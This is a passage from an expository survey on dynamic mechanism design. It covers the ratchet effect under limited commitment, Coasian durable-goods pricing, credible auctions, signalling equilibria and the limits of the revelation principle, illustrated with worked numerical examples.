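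The dynamic pivot mechanism of Bergemann and Välimäki avoids the conflict among the participants, who can see every report and so recompute every payment. But outsiders can read published reports too. If Ann publicly reports that the machine is worth 10 to her, the next firm that rents equipment to her can use that report to set her price. This gives her a reason to understate her value, as the keen traveller had a reason not to book a room.

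## Designing when the designer cannot promise to ignore what it learns

Ann worried that another firm could read her report and raise her price, but the firm that collected the report can do the same. The software company and the hotel avoided this problem because they could commit at the start to rules for the whole relationship. Bergemann and Välimäki assume this throughout their survey. The dynamic pivot mechanism needs little commitment, but a seller that wants revenue needs much more, because what it learns from one sale makes it want to change the terms of the next.

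### A buyer who refuses a fair price

A company rents out a workshop by the day at no cost to itself. Lena may want it on each of two days. Each day is worth the same amount to her, either 10 (with probability 0.7) or 6, and only she knows which. Each morning the company names a price, and she accepts or refuses. Neither of them discounts the future.

If the company can commit, it charges 10 on both days and expects to earn 7 a day, or 14 in all. Charging 6 on both days would bring in 12.

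Now suppose the company cannot commit. It charges 10 on day one, expecting Lena to accept if her value is 10. If she refuses, the company concludes that her value is 6 and charges 6 on day two. If she accepts, it charges 10 again. If her value is 10, she gains nothing by accepting and 4 by refusing, so she refuses.

A lower price on day one does not solve the problem. A buyer whose value is 10 gains 10 − p by accepting a price of p, so she accepts only if p is 6 or less. At any price below 6, a buyer whose value is 6 accepts too, and the company learns nothing. The company can fully separate the two kinds of buyer only at a price of exactly 6, and only if buyers with a value of 6 turn down an offer that leaves them no worse off.

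It cannot be an equilibrium for everyone to refuse a price between 6 and 10 either. A refusal would then tell the company nothing, and it would charge 10 on day two, since 0.7 × 10 is more than 6. Refusing would gain Lena nothing, so she would accept. In equilibrium, buyers with a value of 10 must therefore accept some of the time. Let a be the probability that they do. After a refusal, the company charges 10 if it thinks the chance of a high value is above 0.6, and 6 if it thinks the chance is lower. Only at exactly 0.6 is it willing to mix the two prices, as the equilibrium requires:

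0.7(1 − a) / [ 0.7(1 − a) + 0.3 ] = 0.6

This gives a = 5/14, so the company rents out the workshop on day one with probability 0.7 × 5/14 = 0.25. After a refusal, it charges 6 with probability (10 − p)/4, which leaves a high-value buyer indifferent between accepting and refusing on day one. For example, if p is 9, she gains 1 by accepting and has a one-in-four chance of gaining 4 by refusing.

The company expects to earn 0.25p on day one. On day two it collects 10 from each buyer who accepted and an average of 6 from each who refused, for an expected 2.5 + 4.5 = 7. Expected revenue over both days is highest at p = 10, where it is 9.5.

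The alternative is to charge 6 on day one. Everyone accepts, the company learns nothing, and it charges 10 on day two.

| Plan | Expected on day one | Expected on day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to 10 on both days | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Charge 10 on day one without commitment | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Charge 6 on day one, then 10 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

Without commitment, the company does best to learn nothing on day one. If the relationship lasted ten days, it would charge 6 for nine days and 10 on the last, earning an expected 61 instead of the 70 it could earn with commitment. It would try to learn Lena's value on day one only if the chance of a high value were above 0.84 in a two-day relationship, or about 0.94 in a three-day one. The threshold rises because Lena has more to lose by revealing her value when the relationship is longer.

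Not every buyer thinks this far ahead. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) studies a seller without commitment who sells repeatedly to a mix of naive and sophisticated buyers. A naive buyer behaves like a very impatient one and accepts any price up to her value. If there were more than a 50% chance that Lena was a naive buyer with a value of 10, the company would earn more by charging 10 on day one than by charging 6. If every buyer with a value of 10 were naive, it would expect to earn 15.8, more than it can earn with commitment.

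### Factories, regulators and durable goods

Economists first described the ratchet effect in Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its target received a higher one the next year. Novikov credits Martin Weitzman with the first formal model, in which the planner follows a fixed rule for revising targets. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) lets the planner revise its terms however it likes after seeing the first year's output. The firm privately knows whether its productivity is high or low, and the planner pays it a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit. In equilibrium, a productive firm may hide its productivity or reveal it. To encourage the firm to reveal it, the planner may pay a bigger bonus in the first year than would be best if there were only one year.

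When participants can have many possible types, a designer who cannot commit cannot get all of them to reveal their types. Laffont and Tirole (1985, *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*) study a regulator who pays a firm for a project in each of two periods. The project costs β − e, where β is the firm's inefficiency and e is its effort, and the regulator sees only the cost. If the regulator could commit, it would offer the same terms twice and ignore what it had learned. If it can't commit and the first-period cost reveals β exactly, the regulator leaves the firm no profit in the second period.

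Suppose a firm imitates one whose β is higher by a small amount Δ. In the second period, the regulator sets terms for the less efficient firm, which the real firm can meet with Δ less effort. This is worth Δ, or δΔ after discounting. To deter the imitation, the regulator must set first-period terms under which it costs the firm at least δΔ. But the terms change smoothly from type to type, so a firm that imitates a slightly more efficient one gains about δΔ in the first period, and it can quit before the demanding second-period terms apply. One of the two lies is therefore always profitable, whatever the regulator offers in the first period. Lena's case has the same structure, since a price low enough to win over high-value buyers attracts the others too.

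Laffont and Tirole also show that when firms differ only a little, the regulator does best by getting a wide range of them to behave alike in the first period, even if it would separate them all in a one-period relationship. Gerardi and Maestri find a similar result in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* for an employer and a worker who may deal with each other indefinitely. If both are very patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the employer offers the same contract to productive and unproductive workers.

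A seller of a durable good has a related problem. Suppose the company sells Lena a machine that lasts both days and is worth 20 or 12 to her. If she doesn't buy it on day one, the company will offer it for 6 on day two, when one day's use remains. A high-value buyer would gain 4 by waiting, so she will pay at most 16 on day one. The company expects to earn 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 6 = 13, the same as from renting. If it could commit to not cutting the price, it could charge 20 and expect to earn 14.

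A seller earns less when it has more chances to cut its price. Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a durable-good monopolist would lose nearly all its market power as those chances multiplied. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) computes an example in which the buyer's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller can change its price 200 times, and the discount factor is 0.99. The seller opens at 0.115 and expects to earn 0.058, compared with 0.25 if it could commit to a price of 0.5. *Coasian Dynamics with Set-Valued Allocative Efficiency* (2025) points out that the usual argument assumes that immediate trade is the only efficient outcome with each buyer, and studies markets where this assumption fails.

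Renting can be just as bad for the seller. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) studies a seller who offers a fresh unit every day to a buyer whose value, again between 0 and 1, never changes. With commitment, the seller would earn n/4 over n days. Without it, total revenue in some equilibria stays constant no matter how large n is. When the lowest possible value is close to zero, the price that everyone accepts is also close to zero.

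A seller gives up less to learn a buyer's value when it is more patient than the buyer. Beccuti and Möller (2018), in *Dynamic adverse selection with a patient seller*, find that such a seller should rent by offering a choice between certain and random delivery. Suppose half of all buyers value the workshop at 10 and half at 6, the company does not discount, and buyers discount by 0.6. Charging 6 on both days earns 12 per buyer. The company can instead let each buyer choose on day one between a certain place at 6 and a 40 percent chance of a place, paying 6 only if she gets it. A high-value buyer who takes the first option gains 4 today and nothing tomorrow, when the company charges her 10. The second option gives her 0.4 × 4 today and 0.6 × 4 tomorrow, which is also 4, so she is willing to take the first. If low-value buyers take the second, the company expects 4.2 on day one and 8 on day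 two, or 12.2 in total.

The ratchet effect also weakens when values change. If Lena drew a new value each day, the first day's purchase would reveal nothing about her value on the second, and the company could charge 10 on both days and expect to earn 14 in total. In the intermediate case, where values change but persist, Banchio and Yang (2021) show that a seller who adjusts its prices to the buyer's history without commitment earns no more than it would by posting all its prices in advance. They assume limits on what the seller may infer from unexpected behaviour.

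### Why the revelation principle fails

The revelation principle holds when the designer can commit to a mechanism, because a mechanism that collects honest reports of people's types can play each person's original strategy for them. The designer learns their types but has promised to respond only as the original mechanism would have.

When the designer cannot promise to ignore what it learns, honest reports change what happens next. In one equilibrium, Lena accepts a price of 10 with probability 5/14 if her value is 10. Suppose the company replaces this with a form on which she states her value, and the form carries out her strategy. If she is honest and the company reads the form, it charges 6 on day two whenever she reports 6. She would then report 6 whatever her value. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, credit Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz with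 the first general treatment of this problem, in 2001. Bester and Strausz still had people report their types, but had to let them lie some of the time.

Doval and Skreta restore honesty by separating what the participant reports from what the designer sees. The participant reports her type privately to the mechanism. The mechanism then issues a belief, which is a probability for each possible type, and chooses today's decision based on that belief. The designer sees only the belief and the decision. They prove that such mechanisms can produce every outcome that any mechanism could produce in equilibrium, and that it is enough to look for mechanisms with four properties:

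- Every type is willing to take part.
- Honest reporting is best for every type.
- The beliefs are correct, so they average out to what the designer believed at the start.
- The designer's later choices are best for it, given the belief it receives.

If Lena reports 10, the mechanism rents her the workshop at 10 with probability 5/14 and issues the belief that her value is certainly 10. With the remaining probability, and always if she reports 6, it rents her nothing and issues the belief that her value is 10 with probability 60 percent. In both cases, the company charges 10 on day two. If Lena's value is 10, she gains nothing from either report, so she has no reason to lie.

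The same approach finds the company's best mechanism. Let μ be the issued belief that her value is 10, q the chance of renting today, and r the chance that the company charges 6 tomorrow, which is 1 if μ is below 0.6 and 0 if it is above. Each belief is worth

R(μ) = q [ 10μ − (10/3)(1 − μ) ] + 10μ − (10/3)(1 − μ) r

to the company. The 10/3 is the cost of information rents. Serving a buyer with a value of 6 brings in 6, but it also raises the rent of a buyer with a value of 10 by 4. There are 7/3 of the latter for each of the former, and 6 − 4 × 7/3 = −10/3.

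If the company learns nothing, μ is 0.7 and R is 13. If it learns everything, R is 20 with probability 0.7 and −3.33 otherwise, which also averages 13. R never rises above the straight line joining those two values, so no way of splitting 0.7 into several beliefs earns more than 13 on average. Learning nothing is the safer way to earn this amount, because full learning means charging exactly 6 on day one and relying on low-value buyers to refuse.

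When a sale ends the relationship, the company can do better by learning something about the buyer's value. Suppose Lena wants to buy a single item once, worth 10 to her with probability 0.7 and 6 with probability 0.3, and both sides discount the second day by 0.9. To sell to every high-value buyer on day one, the company must charge 6.40, and it expects to earn 6.10 over the two days. If it instead sells at 10 with probability 5/14 to buyers who report 10, and charges 10 the next day, it expects 2.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 6.55. With commitment, it would expect 7. Selling reveals Lena's value, but the company has no chance to use that information after the sale.

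A seller can reach the same result with an ordinary price of 10 that high-value buyers sometimes refuse. Vasiliki Skreta proved in 2006 that a sequence of posted prices is best when values can lie anywhere in a range, the relationship lasts a fixed number of periods, and the seller sees the buyer's messages. When the seller sees only the issued belief, Doval and Skreta find that rationing can do better. In one version, the seller offers the good for certain at a high price and with some probability at a lower one. Some buyers who choose the lower price do not get the good, and because they remain, the seller can justify a higher price the next period. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this beats posted prices over two periods only when the discount factor is close to 1.

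The advantage may disappear in longer relationships, because a seller with more mechanisms to choose from also has more ways to depart from its plan. *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (Doval and Skreta, 2019) shows that with two possible values and no final date, posted prices are best and rationing earns the same. *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026) reports Skreta's 2015 result for a seller who can auction an unsold good again. At each date, the seller allocates the good to the bidder with the highest virtual value, if that value is positive, and calculates virtual values from its updated beliefs.

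### Contracts, records and rivals

The most direct remedy is a long-term contract, but it has to survive changes that both parties want. Suppose the company and Lena sign a contract that fixes the price at 10 for both days, which protects her from any increase. If she refuses to buy on day one, the company will offer 6 on day two, and she has no reason to insist on paying more. A high-value buyer therefore refuses on day one, as she would without the contract. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, study contracts that the parties can renegotiate this way and find that the best one is closely related to the outcome of selling a durable good without commitment. In Lena's case, the company would offer both days for 16 or the second day alone for 6, and expect to earn 13.

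Other contracts are impossible to sign. Laffont and Tirole note that a government cannot bind its successors, and that nobody can describe tasks or technologies that do not yet exist. They also mention a 1985 study by David Baron and David Besanko in which the regulator promises only to treat the firm fairly in the second period, and the firm promises to stay. The regulator can then separate types in the first period.

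*Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* considers a promise never to raise the price. With this promise, the company can charge Lena 8 on day one. If she is a high-value buyer, she gains 2 on each day by accepting, or 4 on day two by refusing and waiting for the price to drop to 6. The company's expected revenue is 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 6 = 13, so the promise earns it nothing extra in this example.

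A seller can also arrange to learn less. *Purchase history and product personalization* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) studies a firm that sells a basic product in several qualities and later an add-on, such as a printer and then ink. Suppose the ink is worth 10 or 6, and customers who want better printers are more likely to value it at 10. The firm charges 6 for ink if it thinks the chance of a high value is at most 0.6. If every customer got a tailored printer, those with a chance above 0.6 would face a price of 10, and they would buy worse printers to avoid it. If customers with chances between 0.5 and 0.7 all buy the same model, their average is 0.6, and the firm can keep charging 6. The firm therefore offers fewer models in the middle of its range than it would with commitment. It still tailors the best models, because the customers who want them would lose too much by buying a standard one.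 When the firm instead wants to keep the price of the add-on high, it cuts models at the bottom of the range so that even buyers of the cheapest one seem likely to value the add-on highly.

If the company kept no record of day one, or received it only after day two, it would charge Lena 10 on both days and earn the full 14. Buyers can produce the same effect by deleting their cookies. But Doval and Skreta point out that hiding the record does not help if the fact that the relationship continues is itself informative. For example, a seller with an unsold machine knows that nobody bought it, even without a record.

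A third party could hold the data instead. *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* assumes a trustworthy mediator who runs an auction and controls what the seller learns from it. Bester and Strausz showed in 2007 that such a mediator can make honest reporting possible again. But the mediator would not raise the company's revenue from Lena above 13, because the company can see whether she used the workshop on day one. To raise it, the mediator would have to hide her use too. The seller must also be unable to buy or infer the data.

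Rules that apply to everyone can have a similar effect. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026) studies a seller who talks to bidders before deciding whether to hold an auction, and finds that a ban on discriminating between them can raise the seller's payoff because the ban acts as a commitment.

Competition removes the participant's reason to hide information. Suppose a second workshop opens next door on day two, and the two companies compete the price down to zero. Lena then loses nothing by accepting a price of 10 on day one if her value is 10. The first company earns 7 in all, so competition helps Lena more than the company. Workers may even want to reveal their ability. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm, which wants to seem inefficient, with the worker in a model by Bengt Holmström. Employers in that model compete for the worker and base their offers on past performance, so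 the worker tries to seem efficient.

Strong incentives alone do not overcome the ratchet effect among workers. According to *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Edward Lazear argued in 1986 that high piece rates could do so at no loss, but Robert Gibbons then showed that this argument relied on an unstated long-term commitment by the employer. Without that commitment, the more productive workers will not work efficiently.

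### Auctions that bidders can check

Sellers may also be unable to commit to the rules of a single auction. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020) call an auction credible if the seller cannot profit by breaking its rules in a way that no bidder could notice. A second-price auction is not credible because the seller can invent a higher second bid, as with Carla. A first-price auction is credible if everyone knows the reserve price, because the winner pays her own bid, which she knows.

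*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that a seller can also gain by breaking the rules of a first-price auction if only the seller knows its cost. In the paper's example, each of two bidders values a good at 1 or 2, with equal odds, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. The best reserve price is 1 if the cost is 0 and 2 if it is 0.7. A seller with a cost of 0 asks the first bidder for a bid, and he offers 5/3, as a bidder with a value of 2 should. If the seller follows the rules, it earns 5/3. If it instead tells the second bidder that the reserve is 2, he pays 2 half the time, and otherwise the seller goes back to the first bidder, so it earns 11/6 on average. The second bidder can't detect the lie, because a seller with a cost of 0.7 would have told him the same thing.

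Bidders who expect this will bid less, which hurts the seller. With these numbers, the seller could avoid the problem by always setting a reserve of 2, which earns just as much. But when values and costs can lie anywhere in a range, Banchio and colleagues prove that no auction in which the seller contacts each bidder only once can be both credible and as profitable as possible.

An English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, still works even if the seller contacts the bidders privately. Once the first bidder has agreed to some price, the seller's best move is to ask the second to beat it and then return to the first, as the rules require. A Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts, can fail because, after the other bidders have declined, the seller gains by lowering the reserve for the last one, who doesn't know that he is the last.

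Announcing the reserve price publicly also makes the best first-price auction credible, unless the seller makes a deal with a bidder beforehand. The English auction remains credible even then. Banchio and colleagues suggest that these results help explain why informal sales, such as house sales, often involve several rounds of offers.

All these auctions assume that a winner will refuse to pay more than she bid. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) drops this assumption, motivated by online platforms that collect information from users long before they set a price. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each bids half her value, as in an ordinary first-price auction. A winning bid of 0.4 then reveals a value of 0.8. The platform can come back, perhaps under another name, and ask for 0.8, and the bidder has no reason to refuse. Bidders would therefore not bid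 this way, since winning would gain them nothing.

Sornwanee proves that a platform facing a single buyer always charges 0.5, the price it would set if it knew nothing about her, no matter what she tells it. If some message led to a lower price, every buyer with something to gain would send it. The proof also covers random prices, because the platform can only mix prices that are each a best reply to what the message reveals.

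## Finding the equilibrium when actions are signals

Many auctions in use are not truthful mechanisms. To predict the outcome of one, or decide whether to replace it, we have to work out how people will bid. If bidders see each other's bids and will compete again, every bid is also a signal, and its effect depends on how the others interpret it.

### A bid that keeps a rival away

Mona wants a market stall on each of two days. The stall is worth the same to her each day, either 10 (with probability 0.4) or 6, and only she knows which. On day one she has no rival. The seller accepts only bids of 1 or 7, Mona pays what she bids, and the seller publishes her bid. On day two the seller runs a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1. Nils, who values the stall at 8, can enter that auction, but preparing for it costs him 1.

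If Mona values the stall at 10 and Nils enters, he loses the auction and can't recover his preparation cost. If she values it at 6, he wins, pays 6, and gains 1 after costs. He therefore enters if he thinks the chance that her value is 10 is below one half. Mona's total payoff over the two days depends on her bid and on whether Nils enters.

| Mona's value | Bids 1, Nils enters | Bids 1, Nils stays away | Bids 7, Nils enters | Bids 7, Nils stays away |
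|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 18 | 5 | 12 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | −1 | 4 |

A high-value Mona should bid 7 if Nils will take the bid as proof of a high value and stay away. But Nils should draw that conclusion only if Mona would bid 7 with a high value and not with a low one. Her best bid therefore depends on his inference, and the correct inference depends on the strategy we are trying to find.

We can find an equilibrium by guessing a strategy, working out the beliefs it implies, and checking whether the strategy is a best reply to them. Suppose Mona bids 7 if her value is 10 and 1 if it is 6. Nils then knows her value from her bid, so he stays away if she bids 7 and enters if she bids 1. If Mona's value is 10, she gets 12 from bidding 7 and 11 from bidding 1. If it is 6, she gets 4 from bidding 7 and 5 from bidding 1. Each type does best by bidding as we guessed, so this is an equilibrium.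 Economists call it separating because different types act differently.

Now suppose Mona bids 1 whatever her value. Nils learns nothing from the bid, so he still thinks there is a 40 percent chance that her value is high, and he enters. If he would also enter after a bid of 7, a high-value Mona would get 5 from bidding 7 and 11 from bidding 1. She therefore bids 1, and this is also an equilibrium, called a pooling equilibrium. The seller earns an average of 7.8 over the two days in the pooling equilibrium and 7.4 in the separating one.

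### What to believe after a surprise

The pooling equilibrium depends on what Nils would believe after a bid of 7. He never expects to see one, so Bayes' rule does not determine that belief.

Nils might treat a bid of 7 as a mistake that either type of Mona could have made. His belief then stays at 40 percent, he enters, and pooling remains an equilibrium. Or he might notice that a low-value Mona gets at most 4 from bidding 7 and at least 5 from bidding 1, and conclude that only a high-value Mona would bid 7 on purpose. He would then stay away, so a high-value Mona would gain by bidding 7, and pooling would no longer be an equilibrium. The intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987, follows the second line of reasoning by giving no weight to types that could not gain from the surprising action.

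Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, does not rule out pooling here. It requires beliefs after a surprise to be the limit of what people would infer if everyone sometimes made mistakes, as those mistakes become rarer, and the two types of Mona may be equally prone to mistakes. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) use the first kind of rule in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, so a surprising action leaves beliefs about a participant's current type unchanged. They note that a different rule would produce a different set of equilibria.

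Sometimes no rule about how to interpret unexpected bids can narrow down the equilibria. Suppose the chance that Mona's value is 10 is 60 percent instead of 40. If both types bid 1, Nils now stays away, and Mona gets 18 if her value is high and 10 if it is low. No belief Nils could hold would make either type want to bid 7, which would bring her at most 12. The separating equilibrium also survives, because Nils expects to see both bids. There is also a third equilibrium, in which a high-value Mona bids 7 a third of the time. The seller earns 7.6 on average if the types separate and 2 if they pool. To predict the outcome, we then need some other reason to expect one equilibrium, such as the bidders' past behaviour.

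### Payoffs run backwards and beliefs run forwards

The owner of Ann and Ben's machine could plan backwards from the last day. Because the mechanism made honest reports a best reply, each possible situation on day two had a known value before anyone chose an action on day one.

In Mona's game, we can still work out whether Nils enters on day two, and what Mona then gets, for any belief he might hold. But we can't tell which belief will follow a bid of 7 until we know the day-one strategy. So we have to calculate payoffs backwards from the last day, using beliefs that we calculate forwards from the first day.

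Vasal and colleagues express the link in one equation. Let π be the shared belief about everyone's types today, and let γ be a plan that gives the probability of each action for each type. For each participant i and each type θ, the equilibrium plan γ* must satisfy

γ*ᵢ(· | θ) ∈ argmax over γᵢ(· | θ) of E[ u(θ, a) + V( B(π, γ*, a), θ′ ) ]

Here a is today's actions, u is today's payoff, θ′ is the participant's type tomorrow, and V is the participant's expected payoff from tomorrow on. B is Bayes' rule, which turns today's belief and actions into tomorrow's belief. The other participants follow γ*.

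B contains γ* rather than γ because Nils can't see the strategy Mona has privately chosen. She can choose any bid, but he interprets it using the strategy he expects of her. If B contained γ, this would be an ordinary dynamic programming problem, but its solution would assume that Mona could announce her strategy and have Nils believe her. Because γ* appears on both sides of the equation, solving it means finding a fixed point, a strategy that is a best reply to the beliefs it creates.

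### Using what everyone knows

The beliefs can become unmanageable because each participant's information grows every round, as Iyer and colleagues objected. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2014) simplifies the problem by separating what everyone knows from what only one participant knows.

We can imagine that each participant has an adviser who sees only the common information. Mona's adviser doesn't know her value, so he gives her a rule, such as "bid 7 if your value is 10 and 1 if it is 6". The advisers all see the same things, so the game between them has no private information. We can solve it backwards, finding only the equilibrium of a single round at each step.

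This works under certain conditions. The most important is that the common belief must not depend on the strategies people used. That condition would hold for Mona if the seller published her true value before day two, whatever she had bid, because Nils would then learn nothing new from her bid. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, describe when it fails. If someone's private information will matter to them later, others can use that person's actions to predict that person's next actions, even if the information does not directly affect anyone else's payoff. This applies to Nils, who cares about Mona's value only because it determines her bid on day two. People have no reason to signal today's private information if it will not matter to anyone tomorrow.

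Ouyang and colleagues and Vasal and colleagues extended the approach to games with signalling. Both assume that participants' types evolve independently of each other, given actions that everyone can see. They look for equilibria in which each person's action depends only on their current type and on a summary of the common information, chiefly the common belief about everyone's types. Vasal and colleagues call these structured equilibria, and find them in three steps:

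1. For the last date, find an equilibrium of that round for every common belief that could possibly arise.
2. Move back one date and solve the fixed-point equation for every common belief, using the payoffs already found for the following date. Repeat until the first date.
3. Start from the actual initial belief, look up the plan for it, update the belief by Bayes' rule after each round of actions, and look up the next plan.

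The second step is the hard one because nobody knows at that stage which beliefs will arise, so the equation must be solved for all of them, and there are infinitely many. In practice, researchers solve it on a grid of beliefs. Even so, according to *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (2018), the work grows in proportion to the number of dates, whereas without such a decomposition it grows double-exponentially.

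The method can miss equilibria, such as those in which participants punish each other for past actions that no longer reveal anything about anyone's type. But in any equilibrium it finds, no participant can gain by switching to a different strategy, including one that uses the whole history.

### Two neighbours and a shared path

Vasal and colleagues try the method on a game in which two people each decide, on each of two days, whether to provide something that benefits both. For example, Olga and Piet might decide whether to clear snow from a shared path. Each gets 1 on any day that at least one of them clears it. Clearing costs a person either 0.2 or 1.2, the same on both days, with a 10 percent chance of the high cost. Each knows only their own cost.

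On day two, someone with the high cost never clears the path, and someone with the low cost clears it unless the other is likely enough to clear it. Each would therefore like the other to believe their cost is high. Even after fixing what would happen on day two for every possible belief, the equation for day one has several solutions. In one, Olga does nothing on day one and Piet clears the path if his cost is low, so he reveals his cost and learns nothing about hers. In another, they swap roles.

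In a third, Piet and Olga each clear the path on day one with a probability of 74 percent if their cost is low, compared with 89 percent if there were only one day. They clear it less often because doing nothing raises the other's estimate of the chance that their cost is high from 10 to 30 percent. If Piet clears the path on day one and Olga doesn't, he clears it again on day two and she does nothing.

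When the game goes on forever and the discount factor is 0.95, Vasal and colleagues find that the two players almost always learn each other's costs within a few rounds. A low-cost player then averages a payoff between 0.865 and 0.894 per round. Two low-cost players would each get 0.9 by taking turns and at most 0.81 by acting independently.

Solving the equation takes some care even in this small game. Each of the four probabilities, one for each combination of person and cost, can be zero, one or something in between, so there are 81 cases to check for each belief. With ten bidders, two types each and two possible actions, there would be about 3.5 billion cases.

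### Does a structured equilibrium always exist?

Every finite game of this kind has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it need not be a structured one. The usual existence proofs require best replies not to jump when strategies change slightly, but here they can jump because beliefs do. In Mona's game, suppose she never bids 7 when her value is low and does so once in a million times when it is high. A bid of 7 then proves that her value is 10. If that probability drops to zero, the rule of Vasal and colleagues puts Nils's belief back at 40 percent, and his best reply switches from staying away to entering.

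Ouyang and colleagues proved existence for a subclass of games and conjectured that it holds in general. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis report in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (2024) that an example from their 2021 work, *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing*, disproves the conjecture.

This is hard to reconcile with Vasal (2020), *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information*, which offers a general existence proof for the model of Vasal and colleagues. Vasal requires every player to take every action with at least a small probability, finds an equilibrium, and lets that probability shrink to zero. The proof assumes that the limit of a sequence of structured strategies is itself structured, which can fail. Two histories may lead to slightly different beliefs but quite different actions. If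 the beliefs become equal in the limit while the actions remain different, the limit strategy depends on more than the belief, so it is not structured. The conjecture concerned a broader model, so Vasal's result may still be true, but existence is not settled.

Tang and colleagues avoid the jumps by summarising each person's information in a way that does not depend on anyone's strategy. They give one condition on such summaries under which an equilibrium always exists, and another under which people who use only the summaries can reach every sequential equilibrium payoff. When actions are signals, the common belief depends on strategies, and it is an open problem whether any summary of that kind has either property.

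Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, compute equilibria without looking for structure. They adapt a method from poker, in which a program plays against itself many times and shifts each decision towards the actions that would have done better. They add beliefs at every decision point, and require that a single ranking of histories by plausibility could explain all the beliefs and strategies, including those after surprises. They prove that the method works for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An auction is not such a game, since both bidders can gain at the seller's expense. The method also performed well in their experiments on other two-player games.

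When values and bids are continuous, researchers disagree even on how to define equilibrium. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) therefore uses Nash equilibrium, a weaker concept that requires strategies to be best replies only at the start of the game, so its predictions can rely on threats nobody would carry out.

### How far the revelation principle helps

A designer who can choose the rules and commit to them can avoid much of this, because the revelation principle lets it consider only mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, reports can be taken at face value. A designer who can't commit needs Doval and Skreta's modified version of the principle. The revelation principle does not help predict behaviour in an existing auction, because the truthful version of an auction is built from its equilibrium, which has to be found first.

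When participants also take actions between reports, as Nils does when he decides whether to enter, the revelation principle requires a mediator. In Roger Myerson's 1986 version, people report confidentially to the mediator at each stage, and the mediator privately recommends an action to each of them. We then need to consider only equilibria in which people report honestly and follow the recommendations.

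Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed in 2021 that the revelation principle does not hold in general if the equilibrium has to be sequential. Some outcomes then require richer messages than reports and recommendations, because sequential equilibrium restricts what participants can believe after a surprise. The principle still holds when there is only one participant, when participants take hidden actions but have no private information, and when they have private information but take no hidden actions, which covers most of the mechanisms in the earlier sections. It also holds for all multistage games under a form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium that is somewhat more permissive than sequential equilibrium.

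The difficulty is again what players should infer from an unexpected event. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the outcomes that are possible in sequential equilibrium by treating the mediator as a player who can make mistakes. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) points out that this does not suit games in which people simply receive extra signals, because someone who gets an unexpected signal there must conclude that another player has deviated, not that the mediator made a mistake.

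### Other equilibria of a truthful mechanism

Even where the principle holds, it guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be others. Suppose the seller replaces Mona's day-one auction with a form on which she states her value, charges her 7 if she writes 10 and 1 if she writes 6, and publishes the payment. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is pooling, because the form offers the same choices as the auction. If the chance of a high value is 60 percent, Mona prefers the pooling equilibrium whatever her value, and the seller gets 2 instead of 7.6. The colluding pair in the balanced team mechanism exploited a similar gap.

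Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that restricting the search to truthful mechanisms is harmless in every setting only if the designer judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. In one of his examples, two people report their types and the outcome records both reports. Each does equally well if both are honest or both lie, and worse if only one lies, so both lying is also an equilibrium. The designer can remove this second equilibrium by adding a third message that is always better than lying, but worse than honesty once nobody lies. A mechanism that accepts only reports of types cannot include such a message.

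Money can do the same job if values are private, types are independent and payments are unlimited. Suppose two bidders each value a good at 10 or 4, with equal odds, and report their values in a second-price auction. In one equilibrium, the first always reports 10 and the second always reports 4, so the seller earns 4, compared with an average of 5.5 if both are honest. Now add a bet in which the second bidder pays the first 1 if their reports match, and the first pays the second 1 if they differ. If one bidder is honest, the reports match half the time whatever the other reports, so the bet pays zero on average and honesty is still the other's best response. The dishonest reports are no longer an equilibrium, because the first bidder would lose the bet every time, and when her value is 4 she does better to report 4 and win it.

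Whitmeyer shows that bets of this kind can make honesty the only equilibrium if the stakes are large enough. With private values, a participant cares only about how often the others make each report, and the bets force those frequencies towards the honest ones. Participants must be able to afford the stakes, and the designer must know the probabilities to set fair bets.

### When only the participants know the odds

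A designer who does not know the distribution of types usually cannot build the truthful version of a mechanism, because that version plays people's equilibrium strategies for them and those strategies usually depend on the distribution. Participants may know the distribution even when the designer doesn't. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, reviews what such a designer loses by using only truthful mechanisms. *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)* (2018) introduced the revelation gap to measure this loss. For each distribution, a mechanism achieves some share of what the best mechanism for that distribution would achieve, and its guarantee is the smallest such share over all distributions. Hartline defines the gap as the fraction of the best possible guarantee that is lost by using only truthful mechanisms.

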